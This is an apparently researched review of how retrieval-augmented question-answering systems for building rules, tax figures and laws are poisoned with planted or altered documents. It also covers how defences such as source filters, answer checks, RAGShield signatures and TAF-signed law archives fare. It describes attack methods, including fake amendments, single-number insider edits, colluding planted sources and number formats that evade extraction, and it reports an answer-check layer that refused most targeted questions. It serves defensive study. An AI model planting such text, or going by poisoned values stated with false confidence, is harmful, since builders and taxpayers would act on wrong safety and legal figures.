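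A false value can make a rule dangerously loose, or make it stricter, which usually only adds cost. Yingyan He compared both kinds of false value on 127 questions, and each succeeded 18% of the time. The model was apparently no more likely to reject a relaxed safety rule than a tightened one.

### Invented amendments

In each of three cases, Yingyan He added a fake 2026 amendment booklet that changed one value. One increased a stair width from 800 to 900 mm, one shortened the permitted travel distance to an exit from 4.5 to 3.5 metres, and one lowered the height of a roof-edge barrier from 1,100 to 1,000 mm. The system answered each question three times with the two-document index and three times with a 70-document index that included genuine amendment booklets. All 18 answers repeated the invented value and said a 2026 amendment had replaced the original.

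The strict test counted no successful attacks, because the answers still quoted the true value before calling it outdated. The scoring marked ten of the 18 answers as correct and the other eight as partly correct, but a builder who read these answers would use the false number. Any evaluation that only checks whether the right number appears would miss this attack, which works like the false updates in *DenialRAG*.

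Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but the system also confused versions when nobody was attacking it. On September 12, 2026, Yingyan He asked it 12 questions about editions and dates. Five tested whether the system would present a rule as current before it took effect. With the larger indexes, it did so once, giving the 2026 rule for blocks with a storey 18 metres or more above ground without saying that the rule would take effect 18 days later. It also failed both questions that tested whether it could name the edition a value came from. In one of them, the value was the same in the 2019 edition and its 2026 replacement, and the system credited the older edition.

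When Yingyan He asked directly whether a rule was in force, the system answered correctly. The larger indexes held this information, but the system applied it only when the question was about dates. An operator could store the edition and start date with every passage and have the agent state both in each answer.

An agent can also check a supposed amendment by finding the clause in the official booklet on the ministry's website. Matching the title isn't enough, because a fake amendment could use the title of the genuine 2026 amendment booklet for Approved Document B.

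### Wrong answers in the same firm wording

Planted documents lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, from 89.6% to 68.0%. The share of assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points, from about 63% to 59%. An answer counted as assertive if it used a word such as "must" or "shall" and did not hedge or mention conflicting sources. These figures cover both targeted and untargeted questions, so accuracy on the targeted questions fell further.

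A model's firm wording may be a poor guide to how sure it is, because the official guidance and the planted text are both worded firmly. Yingyan He therefore asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. It gave the top rating to 95% of its answers with the clean index and 75% with the poisoned one. On the targeted questions, only 12% of the 134 top-rated answers were fully correct. A user can't rely on the system's tone or its stated confidence to decide which values to look up.

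### Three defences in eight combinations

Yingyan He tested three layers of defence, each of which could be on or off:

- **Source filter.** Before the model sees any passages, this layer re-ranks them by similarity to the question, by source and by signs of manipulation, such as near-duplicates. It favours files that appear on a list of approved documents with a matching content hash.
- **Value table.** This layer compares relations in the graph with 145 official values extracted beforehand, and removes any that contradict them.
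- **Answer check.** After the model has answered, a small language model compares each sentence with the evidence it cites. If the evidence does not support a sentence, the system withholds the answer and tells the user to consult the original document.

The source filter's score for a passage is

score = α · similarity + β · trust − γ · outlier

where α, β and γ are fixed weights. Trust is 2 for a passage from an approved file with the right hash and −1 for a planted one. The filter can therefore reject a false passage without judging anything it says.

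All eight combinations were tested against the graph attack, with 72 targeted and 78 untargeted questions asked against the same poisoned index. The table gives the share of answers in each category.

| Layers in use | Attack succeeded | Refused, targeted | Correct, targeted | Correct, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Source filter | 2% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Value table | 17% | 0% | 45% | 87% |
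| Source filter and value table | 2% | 1% | 84% | 91% |
| Answer check | 5% | 72% | 5% | 15% |
| Value table and answer check | 5% | 69% | 7% | 18% |
| Source filter and answer check | 0% | 77% | 19% | 32% |
| All three | 0% | 80% | 17% | 23% |

The registered pass mark was an attack success rate of at most 7.9%, half the undefended rate. Every combination of defences passed except the value table alone. But the four that included the answer check passed by refusing 69% to 80% of the targeted questions, and their accuracy on untargeted questions fell by 58 to 74 percentage points.

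The answer check failed partly because of how Yingyan He connected it to LightRAG. LightRAG cites whole files, so the check had to compare each sentence with many unrelated passages. In the registered tests, it never found a contradiction, and every refusal came from a sentence it could not confirm. If the check were given the specific passage that supported each sentence, it might do much better, but it would still have trouble with planted evidence. Without the source filter, 110 of the 115 wrong answers that got past the check cited a planted passage that did support the false claim.

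The value table had no measurable effect. It covered only about half the questions, and the false relations mostly contradicted the conditions under which a rule applied, not its numerical value. The table also left the planted passages in place.

The layers can't be judged one at a time, because the effect of each depends on the others. The interaction between the source filter (F) and the answer check (C) is

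[accuracy(F, C) − accuracy(C)] − [accuracy(F) − accuracy(none)]

For targeted questions, using unrounded figures, this is (19.4 − 4.6) − (85.6 − 42.1), or about −29 points. The filter added 43.5 points by itself but only 14.8 alongside the answer check, which withheld many of the answers the filter had corrected. A company that measured each layer separately and added the gains would get a badly wrong total.

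### What a zero means for 100 questions

Suppose a tester asks three versions of the system 100 questions about values an attacker has targeted. The counts below are close to the rates in the thesis.

| | No defence | Source filter | All three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 42 | 86 | 17 |
| Wrong, with the attacker's value | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong or incomplete in another way | 42 | 12 | 3 |
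| Refused | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Attack success rate | 16% | 2% | 0% |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 42% | 86% | 85% |
| Accuracy among all questions | 42% | 86% | 17% |

The full defence looks best by attack success rate, but a program that refused every question would also have a rate of zero. If the tester leaves refusals out of the accuracy figure, the full defence looks about as good as the filter alone. Only the last row shows that it gives fewer correct answers than a system with no defence.

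Refusing can be useful, since a wrong stair width may do much more harm than a few minutes spent checking the official document. In this example, the full defence gives 11 fewer wrong answers than the filter and refuses 80 more questions, or about seven refusals for each error avoided. That could be acceptable for life-safety questions. But most questions in normal use will not be targeted, and on the untargeted questions in the thesis there were about 20 refusals for each error avoided. People who get that many refusals will probably stop using the system.

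None of the defences reviewed in the thesis had a published refusal rate alongside its attack success rate, although some had a published overall accuracy, from which readers can infer the refusal rate. An operator choosing a defence should ask for the numbers of correct, wrong and refused answers on both poisoned and clean questions.

### How unlisted text reached the model

The source filter looks like clearly the best defense, since it kept out the planted passages and barely reduced accuracy. In one run with all three layers, the candidates included about 55 planted passages per question, but none of the 2,876 passages that reached the model came from a planted document.

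With only the filter, five of the 216 answers to targeted questions still gave the attacker's value but not the true one. None of the five cited a planted passage. For two of the affected questions, Yingyan He recorded the model's full input three times each. The false claim appeared in the graph descriptions all six times and never in the passages.

When LightRAG built the index, it merged claims from the planted documents into its descriptions. If an official document gives a stair width of 800 mm and a planted one gives 900 mm, the merged description may include both values without identifying which document each came from. The filter can remove the planted passage, but it has no source to check for the description.

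The same thing happened to genuine text. Yingyan He added a real 2026 amendment to Approved Document B and asked 20 questions that depended on it:

| The amendment | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Not in the index | 3 of 20 |
| In the index but not on the approved list | 17 of 20 |
| In the index and on the approved list | 16 of 20 |

The filter should have kept the unlisted amendment from the model, but the system answered about as well as it did when the amendment was approved. For 16 of the questions, the amendment had distinctive wording that Yingyan He could trace. When the amendment was unlisted, that wording still reached the model through graph descriptions for 14 of the 16, but never through passages.

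The filter therefore lowered the score only slightly, partly because of this leak. If the operator closed the leak, the system would probably answer as if an unlisted amendment were absent, and the score could fall towards three out of 20. The filter also didn't reduce accuracy on the ordinary questions, because every official file was already on the list and got the same trust score. Even that result depended on the settings, since a version that looked for signs of manipulation in a different way lost 32 points of accuracy on clean documents.

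Yingyan He recommends approving documents before the system indexes them, so that a rejected document never gets into a description. This would have stopped every attack in the thesis, but it would also delay genuine amendments until someone approves them. The operator can reduce the delay by watching the ministry's announcements and preparing for each start date, which the ministry often gives months or years ahead.

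Approval before indexing doesn't help if the operator later finds that an approved document was false. Deleting its passages may leave its claims in the merged descriptions. *Lightfoot* (2026) presents a graph system that keeps a separate description for each passage. It is designed so that

delete(B, G(A ∪ B)) = G(A)

where A and B are two sets of documents and G is the store that the system builds from them. Deleting B leaves exactly what the system would have built if it had never read B. The system also has to clear B from its saved extractions, topic summaries and other caches.

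*Keep Your Receipts* (2026) instead labels every item in the graph with the source statements that support it. Its software derived 24,381 items that a search could return from 2,785 statements in biomedical abstracts, or almost nine per statement. Most were relations that the software inferred by applying general rules. An operator who withdraws a paper has to find every item that depended on it, and without labels the only safe method may be to rebuild the graph.

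### Limits, and errors by the publisher

The thesis tested one system with one answering model, on one country's guidance in English. Yingyan He both wrote the questions and analysed the results, although a second language model agreed with the scoring on 50 of the 58 explanatory answers it checked. The main experiments used only two documents, so attacks might succeed less often in a larger collection, where more official text competes with the planted passages. The planned test of the defences against planted passages, the stronger of the two main attacks, did not take place.

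Attackers who knew about the defences did no better, but this is weak evidence that the defences are robust. The source filter removed all their passages, so the other layers had nothing to act on. None of these attackers wrote text designed to survive in the merged descriptions, the only route that stayed open.

The thesis also doesn't explain how an attacker would get a document into the corpus. If a company indexes only files from the government's website, the attacker might need a careless employee or a download program that accepts files from elsewhere. An attacker who changed the official file at the publisher would not need to add a document. If the operator then took the altered file and its hash from the same website, the source filter would give the false value its highest trust score.

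Official files can contain wrong values without any attack. In September 2026 the ministry corrected guidance on energy use that it had published in March. According to its letter, *Amendments to Approved Documents L (Energy and greenhouse gas emissions) and F* (2026), the guidance gave a height of 1.48 metres a tolerance of plus or minus 25% instead of minus 25% only, and a table listed one type of wall as "No heat loss" instead of "Heat loss". The ministry caught these errors before the guidance takes effect, which will be in March 2027 at the earliest. But both versions are called the 2026 edition. An approved list made in March would mark the faulty file as approved and rank it above the corrected one until somebody updated the list.

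Other corrections, such as those in *Notice of correction to Approved Document B 2019 edition* (2019) and *Amendments to Approved Document B (fire safety)* (2025), took effect on the day they were published, which left no time to prepare. Signed official texts would help an operator tell the versions apart.

The value table might protect better against a false official value than it did against the graph attack. If the operator extracted it from an earlier edition, it would flag any number it covered that had since changed, and a reviewer could check each change against the ministry's letters, which often list the affected tables and paragraphs. An intruder who controlled the website could also forge a letter, so the reviewer could compare the value with a printed copy or telephone the ministry.

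## RAGShield: signatures and trust scores on every document

If the ministry signed its guidance, an operator could confirm where a file came from without phoning anyone. A publisher uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from a file, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) builds a defence around such signatures for government question-answering systems, which tell people how much tax they owe or which benefits they can claim. Patil cites an official count of 89 such services across 28 US federal agencies.

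Patil has published two quite different versions of RAGShield. The original combines signatures with several other layers. The revision focuses on altered numbers, which the original often missed.

### From a signed file to an answer

The original design has five layers:

1. Provenance. Before indexing a document, the system compares its content hash with the publisher's, checks the signature and looks for text hidden in the file.
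2. Ranking. The system sorts sources into tiers, with authoritative government publications at the top, and ranks passages by both similarity and trust.
3. Labels and document checks. Each passage carries a label recording how far the system trusts it, and the label stays with the passage through later processing. The system also compares each new document with those it already holds.
4. Answers. The system cites the provenance of its sources and applies any restrictions in the labels, for example on personal data.
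5. Audit. A log links each question to the documents and answer, so staff can investigate a suspicious one.

The ranking layer multiplies the usual similarity score by the trust score of the source:

score(Q, T) = Sim(Q, T) × trust(T)

Suppose someone asks for the deadline for a tax return. An unsigned page of unknown origin has a similarity of 0.90 to the question, and a signed notice from the tax agency has 0.75. On similarity alone, the page comes first. If the operator sets trust at 0.5 for the page and 1.0 for the notice, the order reverses:

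- unsigned page: 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45
- signed notice: 0.75 × 1.0 = 0.75

The notice ranks above the page as long as the page's trust score is below 0.75/0.90, or about 0.83. But the formula only changes the order, so if the system gives the model five passages and only two trusted ones cover the subject, the page still reaches the model. An insider who signs a false text with the agency's key also gets a trust score of 1.0 for it. With a similarity of 0.90, that text would rank above the genuine notice.

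The labels address a problem that appeared in the LightRAG test, where planted claims reached the model through merged descriptions that had lost their sources. A label that survived the merging would let the system exclude or flag such a description. Patil reports detections only for the provenance layer and the document checks, so the labels' contribution is unknown.

Patil acknowledges that most government documents have no signatures yet. The US Government Publishing Office already signs the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and Patil suggests extending the practice to other agencies in stages. Until those agencies sign their documents, an operator must either leave out much official text or accept unsigned documents.

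### No successful attacks in 200 questions

Patil tested the original design with 200 queries, 63 attack documents and 500 passages from Natural Questions, a set of general questions answered from Wikipedia. The table gives the attack success rate for each kind of attacker. The column for document checks gives the results for the third layer alone.

| Attacker | No defence | Signatures alone | Document checks alone | Full RAGShield |
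|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with unsigned documents | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with forged signatures | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Someone who hides text in a file | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 8% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who also knows the defence | 11% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Signatures stopped everyone without a key but had no effect on insiders. On their own, the document checks stopped all five attackers. This experiment therefore gives no evidence that the ranking formula adds protection, although it might help against an attack that gets past the checks.

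The attacks were also weak. Even with no defence, they succeeded on only 16 to 26 of the 200 questions, far below PoisonedRAG's rates. None of the 200 attempts succeeded against the full system, but the true success rate could still be as high as 1.9% (95% interval), and a stronger attack might succeed more often.

Patil simulated the signatures, so the test did not cover lost keys, careless signing or other failures of a real system. The test also used simulated versions of the rival defences, including RobustRAG, which has a model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. Patil concludes that RAGShield outperformed RobustRAG against insiders and attackers who adapt, but the published figures show a 0% attack success rate for both in those tests. RobustRAG let through only one attack across all the tests, from an outsider.

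The test questions are another weakness, since they cover general knowledge from Wikipedia, which has little to do with tax tables and benefit rules. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and found that most used general-purpose questions and attackers who did not adapt to the defence. Patil did include an attacker who knew how RAGShield worked and added false documents that supported one another.

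### Edits to documents already in the corpus

Patil then looked for an attack that would defeat the full system. An insider replaced 20 existing documents with copies that each had one number changed, such as a year. The attack succeeded on 35 of 200 questions (17.5%), a higher rate than any attack in the main test achieved against an undefended system.

The document checks failed because they examine only new documents and treat the existing corpus as the standard for comparison. They would probably have missed these edits anyway. The contradiction check compares documents' vectors rather than what the documents assert. It looks for pairs with a similarity between 0.55 and 0.92, which are close enough to share a subject but too different to be copies. The edited documents had an average similarity of 0.9964 to the originals, well above that range.

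Other defences have the same difficulty. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) combined agreement between documents with several other warning signs. The system caught every document with planted instructions but none with a swapped name or number. Each test had only about 15 poisoned documents, so the true detection rate for swaps could be as high as 20%.

Patil recommends recording a content hash for every document at the start and requiring a new approval for any change. This would catch a silent replacement, unless the insider also approves changes.

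The checks also depend on the starting corpus being clean. Patil poisoned part of it in advance and measured the success rate again:

| Share of starting corpus poisoned | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 2% | 0% | 0% to 5.2% |
| 5% | 5.7% | 2.2% to 13.8% |
| 10% to 20% | 12.9% | 6.9% to 22.7% |

The intervals are consistent with a test of 70 questions, in which 5.7% is four successes. That is too few to show that 2% is safe and 5% is not. The direction is plausible, though, because a new falsehood doesn't look unusual when the corpus already contains similar ones. An operator would have to audit an old collection before installing RAGShield on it.

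### A bound that fails for targeted attacks

Patil also offers a mathematical guarantee for a partly signed corpus:

attack success rate ≤ unsigned share of documents × success rate without defence

If every document must have a valid signature, the unsigned share is zero, and the bound is correctly zero for anyone who can't sign. The bound doesn't apply to insiders, whose success rate against signatures alone was the same as with no defence. The revised paper proves that this must be true of any system that checks only signatures.

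Once the operator admits some unsigned documents, the bound no longer follows, even for outsiders. Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents are unsigned and attacks succeed 90% of the time without a defence. The formula gives a limit of 1% × 90%, or 0.9%, which would be right if each answer depended on one document drawn at random and the attacker could corrupt only the unsigned ones. But an attacker can write five of the 100 unsigned documents to match one question and have all five retrieved.

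PoisonedRAG shows how far off the formula can be. The attack added five passages per question to a corpus of 2.7 million. If all the original passages had been signed and the system had admitted the five unsigned ones on equal terms, the formula would have given a success rate of about 0.0002%, which is their share of the corpus. The actual rate was 97%. Patil's paper also cites another attack in which ten planted passages achieved 98.2% retrieval success.

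An attacker may need fewer than five passages. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) reports that in most successful PoisonedRAG attacks, one planted passage was enough to reproduce the wrong answer. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave a defended system five passages per question and varied how many were false. The wrong answer appeared for 2% of questions when no passages were false, 13% when one was and 42% when two were.

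The ranking formula can keep a planted unsigned passage out of the top results if enough signed passages cover the same subject. If unsigned documents have a trust score of 0.5, a planted passage with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.45, and it stays out of the top five only if at least five signed passages score higher. That is likely for a much-discussed rule but unlikely for an obscure one, even if the corpus holds few unsigned documents. An operator who has to admit unsigned text could let the agent use it to find a signed source but not as the basis for an answer.

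### When the law changes

The revised RAGShield stops relying on vectors to find altered numbers. Many encoders build a passage's vector by averaging a vector for each token. If a passage has n tokens and an edit changes t of them, Patil argues that the passage's vector moves by at most

(t/n) × B

where B is the largest change in any one token's vector. One changed token in a hundred can therefore move the average by no more than a hundredth of B, whether the edit adds one dollar or 50,000. The proof has a gap, because it assumes that the other tokens' vectors stay the same, and in modern encoders each one depends on the surrounding words. The measurements support the conclusion all the same. Across 174 altered passages, the average similarity to the original was 0.9989, and a deduction raised from $22,500 to $72,500 still scored 0.9998.

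The revision instead extracts each amount or percentage, identifies what it refers to, and stores it in a registry. The software compares each value in a passage with the values from other sources. It marks the value as verified if more than 80% of them agree with it, and as suspicious if none do. It then replaces any passage containing a suspicious value with the most trusted passage that gives the majority figure.

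This method caught all 430 attacks in a test on 2,742 passages from the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. A defence based only on vectors missed 82% of them. Attackers who knew how the method extracted numbers got past it in 43 of 139 tests by writing numbers in forms the software didn't recognise. Every failure was in the extraction, so better software for reading numbers would probably fix many of them.

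A more basic problem is that a true new value looks the same as an attack. Patil's examples give $23,500 as the correct yearly contribution limit for a 401(k), a workplace retirement account, and $24,500 as the poisoned value. But $24,500 is the real limit for 2026, according to the IRS's *401(k) limit increases to $24,500 for 2026, IRA limit increases to $7,500* (2025), so an agent that replaced it with $23,500 today would be giving last year's limit.

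The standard deduction, an amount that taxpayers can subtract from their income, is a harder case. Patil treats $15,000 as the correct figure for a single person and $15,500 as an attack. Columbia Gorge News confirms that the 2025 figure had been $15,000, but a law signed on July 4, 2025 raised it to $15,750, according to the IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions*. Sorting values by tax year would not separate $15,000 from $15,750, because both were official figures for 2025. The genuine change was also larger than the simulated attack, so any limit on the size of changes that blocked the attack would also have blocked the genuine change.

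Suppose the first notice with the new $15,750 deduction enters a corpus in which three older publications still give $15,000. Because of this mismatch, the software marks the new amount as suspicious and swaps in a passage with the old one, even though the notice has a valid signature.

Patil partly anticipates the problem by including a calendar of expected updates. The IRS usually publishes new amounts in October or November, and the software sends changes published at other times to a person for review. A review would have been reasonable in July 2025, provided the agent did not keep stating the old deduction as fact in the meantime.

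The reported false-alarm rate of zero doesn't cover such cases, because Patil measured it on 100 Wikipedia passages that contained no government figures for the software to compare. A better test would replay several years of real amendments and count how many the system delayed or reversed.

The operator could record which body sets each value, instead of counting sources, and let a newer signed document from that body replace older ones from the date it takes effect. This would handle honest changes well, but it would also let one insider at that body change the answer, so the operator should have a second person compare each new value with the law.

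### Defences that count agreement

Several other 2026 defences also look for agreement among sources. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, divide the work among several AI agents so that the one writing the answer never sees the retrieved text. One agent reduces the documents to short factual claims. Another scores the risk of each claim:

R = I × (1 − S)

I is the claim's influence, measured by how much the answer changes without it. S is the claim's support, the share of other documents' claims on the same subject that agree with it. The system rejects any claim with a risk above 0.65.

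A single planted claim with an influence of 0.9 and no support has a risk score of 0.9, so the system rejects it. If the attacker plants two documents that agree and no other document covers the subject, each claim has full support and a risk score of zero. A genuine amendment published this morning would score 0.9, the same as the single planted claim.

Across five sets of questions, RAGShield reduced the average attack success rate from 27.5% to 2.1%, but planted documents that supported one another passed the audit 70.3% of the time. The system also declined 40% of ordinary questions, which the attack success rate doesn't measure. With refusals included in the total, it answered about 49% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 53% for an undefended system.

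Yu and colleagues make a good case for enforcing a check's result outside the model that writes the answer. When they only told a model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious text, it still endorsed the false claim in 24% of queries, down from 34%.

TriShieldRAG adds its trust signals together instead of multiplying them:

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × agreement + 0.20 × relevance

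Agreement here means how many words a document shares with the others that the search returned. Mohanty and colleagues expected this signal to work as long as fewer than half the retrieved passages were false. It began to favour false passages when they made up 21% of those retrieved on one corpus, 25% on another and 56% on a third. On the first corpus, two planted passages among five retrieved would be enough to cause this.

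The full defence, which also filters documents and polls three models from different companies, cut the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. When the attacker left out the copied question and used an ordinary title, the success rate was 62% with the defence and 56% without it. The three models agreed most when all five passages were false, with an agreement score of 0.96 out of 1, and 99% of the answers were then wrong. The models had all read the same passages, so their agreement showed only that the passages were consistent.

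The provenance scores also had an unrealistic advantage. Mohanty and colleagues labelled the planted documents as poisoned beforehand, and they acknowledge that a real operator would not know which documents were poisoned. RAGShield's signatures could label outsiders' documents correctly without that knowledge, but an insider's documents would still get the top score.

*Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares documents from separate institutions, such as hospitals, and learns over time which sources to trust. With one large model, it cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 5% on medical notes and from 73% to 16% on general questions. A much simpler filter that looks for repeated keywords cut it to 8% and 18%. The paper's method assumes that fewer than half the sources are malicious and that malicious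 sources don't work together. The second assumption fails, even without collusion, when several websites copy the same altered database.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* observes that recent defences of this kind compare sources with one another but don't check values against an authoritative table. RAGShield's registry is close to such a table, but Patil builds it from the corpus it is supposed to check. When all three sources in the registry were false, detection fell from 83% to 46%. When two of the three were false, the software still detected a conflict but could flag the correct value as suspicious.

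*Socrates-RAG* (2026) takes a more promising approach for official facts. When the retrieved passages conflict, it identifies one fact that would decide between the possible answers and searches for an independent record of that fact. It did better than the comparison method in eight of 48 test scenarios, worse in one and the same in 39, a gain of 14.6 percentage points in safe accuracy. The approach works only if the agent can find such a record and the attacker doesn't control it. For the standard deduction, that record would be the text of the July 2025 law, which settles the amount no matter how many older pages disagree.

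## The Archive Framework: laws with a signed and repeatable history

An agent that reads the law to settle a disputed figure needs a genuine copy. The Archive Framework (TAF) is open-source software that governments use to sign every version of the laws they publish, so that anyone who copies the laws can detect later tampering. The Open Law Library, a non-profit, created it in 2019 with a New York University laboratory led by the computer scientist Justin Cappos, according to the NYU Center for Cyber Security's *Preserving the Letter and the Context of the Law Through TAF* (2026). TAF extends The Update Framework (TUF), an earlier system for protecting software updates that is based partly on Cappos's research.

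### A legal duty to let readers check

More than 20 US states have enacted the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act, which sets rules for official laws published online. Washington, D.C.'s version requires the publisher to give users a way to check that a text is unaltered, according to the D.C. Council's *Authentication of official electronic record*. The law also creates a presumption that an authenticated text is an accurate copy.

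The act does not prescribe a technology, an approach that the Uniform Law Commission's *The Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* (2019) calls "outcomes-based". Congress signs PDF files, while Minnesota and Iowa let readers upload a file and check its hash (Coles, 2023, *Examples of Authentication in Federal and State Government Documents*). An intruder who controlled the website could probably make an upload check approve an altered file. TAF's designers assumed that an attacker might fully control the server that holds the laws.

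Vaderna, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Legal Document Security and Accessibility with TAF*, count 14 US jurisdictions that use The Archive Framework (TAF), including Baltimore, the City of San Mateo and several tribal governments. Two governments' own pages support this. The D.C. Council keeps a public repository of authentication data for its laws, and the Maryland governor's office announced in *Governor Moore and the State of Maryland Launch Modernized Platform* that the state uses TAF for its regulations. Maryland also offers the complete regulations in XML, which software can read easily, and mentions AI models as one use.

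Even a verified copy may not be the legally binding text. The Maryland Division of State Documents' *COMAR Online*, from the state's older website, describes the printed regulations as the official and enforceable version.

### Four signed files

TUF protects a collection of documents with four signed files. Each file belongs to a role, which is a set of keys with one job. The last column gives advice from Open Law Library's *Updater Implementation*, a guide to TAF.

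| Role | What its file lists | Where to keep the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys for every role, and how many must sign | Offline |
| Targets | The approved documents and their hashes | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets file | Online |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot file | Online |

The number of keys that must sign is called the signature threshold. The reader's software starts from a root file it already trusts. It uses the keys listed there to check the timestamp file, the snapshot file and the targets file in turn, and then compares the document's hash with the approved one. Someone who steals only an online key can't approve a false document, because approval requires the targets keys.

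When the publisher replaces its root keys, both the old and the new keys must sign the new root file. If the old file required two signatures and the new one requires three, the new file needs two signatures from old keys and three from new ones. Software that has been offline for years can follow the chain of signatures from one root file to the next.

Signatures alone don't stop an attacker from serving an old document that the publisher really did sign. The Update Framework's *Security* describes three such attacks:

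- **Rollback.** The attacker offers a version older than one the reader has already seen. The software refuses version 40 if it has seen version 41.
- **Mix and match.** The attacker combines files that were never current at the same time. The snapshot file lists which versions belong together.
- **Freeze.** The attacker keeps serving version 41 after the publisher has released version 42. The signatures and version numbers are all correct, so only an expiry date can expose this attack.

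Every signed file has an expiry date, and the timestamp file expires particularly soon, according to The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata*. When a file expires and no new one arrives, the software reports that it may be missing updates. Without this check, an agent could keep quoting a repealed rule indefinitely.

### Checking every past version

TUF checks only the latest version and treats older ones as a possible attack. But courts often need the wording that applied when an event took place. TAF therefore stores TUF's signed files in Git, which saves each state of a collection as a commit. Each commit's identifier is a hash of its contents and the previous commit's identifier, so changing an old version changes the identifiers of all later ones.

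Publishing an amendment takes four steps:

1. Staff save the new text as a commit in the repository that holds the laws.
2. TAF records the commit's identifier in a separate authentication repository.
3. Staff plug in hardware keys, small devices that sign without revealing the secret key, until TAF has enough signatures.
4. The reader's copy of TAF checks each new signed state in order and confirms that the laws match the recorded commits. If a check fails, it stops and keeps the last valid version.

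TAF checked all 3,346 signed states of San Mateo's laws in 20.8 seconds, not counting the download, and an update with one new state took less than 0.3 seconds.

The signed files in old versions will have expired, and the Open Law Library's guide says that TAF redefines TUF's expiry check. TAF also has no secure source of the current time. An operator who relies on TAF should therefore occasionally compare their latest version with another copy, in case someone is withholding updates.

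The publisher can also sign the dates on which each version applies. An agent could then retrieve the version published as applying on January 1, 2023, which would help with overlapping rules like those for second staircases in England. If the publisher later corrects the text, TAF keeps both versions, so a lawyer can see what people could have read at the time.

### Two keys out of three

Suppose three officials hold one signing key each, and an attacker has a 1% chance of gaining control of each key in a year, independently of the others. If the publisher requires two signatures, the chance that the attacker gets enough keys is

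3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

where p is the chance for one key. The first term covers the three ways of getting exactly two keys, and the second covers getting all three. The result is about 34 times lower than the risk with a single key.

A higher threshold makes theft harder but also makes the publisher more likely to lose the ability to sign. The last column assumes that each official also has a 1% chance of losing or breaking their key.

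| Signatures required | Attacker can sign | Publisher can no longer sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

With a threshold of one, extra keys make the system less safe, because any one of them is enough to sign. Open Law Library's *Quick Start* uses this threshold by default, and its example has three root keys but requires only one signature. An attacker with any one of those keys could assign new keys to every other role. The library's other guide recommends a higher threshold for the root file, but each publisher chooses its own. An operator can check the thresholds in a publisher's root file.

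The 0.03% figure also assumes the keys are compromised independently. If the officials keep their keys in the same office, one burglar can take all three. Suppose half of each key's 1% risk comes from a single event that would expose all three keys. The chance that the attacker gets at least two is then about 0.51%, or 17 times as high.

If all three officials plug their keys into the same computer, malware on it could display the correct law while submitting an altered one for signing, so the attacker may not need to steal the keys. Vaderna and colleagues argue that an attacker would need physical access to several keys or would have to coerce their holders, but that is true only if the officials use separate computers and check what they are signing.

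Some systems also assign the same people to several roles. Sigstore is a project that signs open-source software. Its *root signing* requires signatures from three of five people for the root file, and the same five hold the targets keys. This reduces the number of keys that must stay safe offline, but anyone who gains control of three people's keys can sign the root file and may be able to sign for the targets role too.

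### What a reader can confirm

Vaderna and colleagues, who include TAF's developers, tested seven attacks on TAF. It detected five, including an attempt to change the date on which a law applied. It did not detect an attacker who had enough keys for every role. In the seventh attack, the attacker deleted recent versions from both repositories. Existing users got an error, but the shortened history looked valid to anyone downloading the laws for the first time.

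What a reader can confirm therefore depends on how they got the text:

| Source of the text | What the reader can confirm |
|---|---|
| The government's website | Nothing about the signatures, unless they also run TAF |
| A first download through TAF | The publisher's keys signed every version in it |
| An update to an earlier download | Nobody has since changed or removed a version they already had |
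| A download compared with an independent copy | Whether either one lacks versions that the other has |

The first row matters because most people, and many agents, read law on websites. Stelae, a companion program, serves laws from these repositories as they are and leaves the checking to TAF, so readers have to trust that whoever runs the server has checked them.

A first download also needs a trusted starting point, because an attacker could set up a complete, correctly signed repository in a government's name. The Open Law Library's guide suggests calling the publisher to ask for the identifier of a valid commit. An operator has to do this only once, since TAF can check all later versions from that commit.

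The Open Law Library says that TAF mainly aims to detect an attack and halt the update. An intruder can still alter what a website displays. The library's claim is more modest and more accurate than Cappos's statement in Maryland's press release that TAF "stops bad actors from changing the law in the first place".

Independent copies make deletion easier to detect. *Building Networks of Trust for Legal Preservation with TAF* (Nikolić, Vaderna and colleagues, 2026) describes how the National Indian Law Library copies and checks the laws of five tribal governments every 24 hours. The library signs a record of each version it receives. These records form a transparency log, a public history that helps others notice when a publisher later denies or removes a text.

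The designers want libraries that hold copies to "witness rather than vote", because a government could pressure most of the institutions in its country to change theirs. The designers have not worked out how to resolve a dispute between two logs. An agent that finds such a dispute should report both versions instead of choosing the more common one.

### A manifest for an agent's index

TAF's protection ends when an operator processes the law for an agent. Even the library's software adds styling, links, headers and footers to each page at this stage, so the hash of the finished page no longer matches the file the tribe signed, although the law is the same.

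The operator can extend the record with a manifest, a signed list of what went into the index and what came out. It gives the content hash of each source file, the version and settings of each program, and the hash of the resulting passages. A second party, such as an auditor or a university, can download the same sources, run the same programs and check whether

H(B(D, v, s)) = h

where D is the set of source files, v the software versions, s the settings, B the process that builds the passages, H the hash function and h the hash in the manifest.

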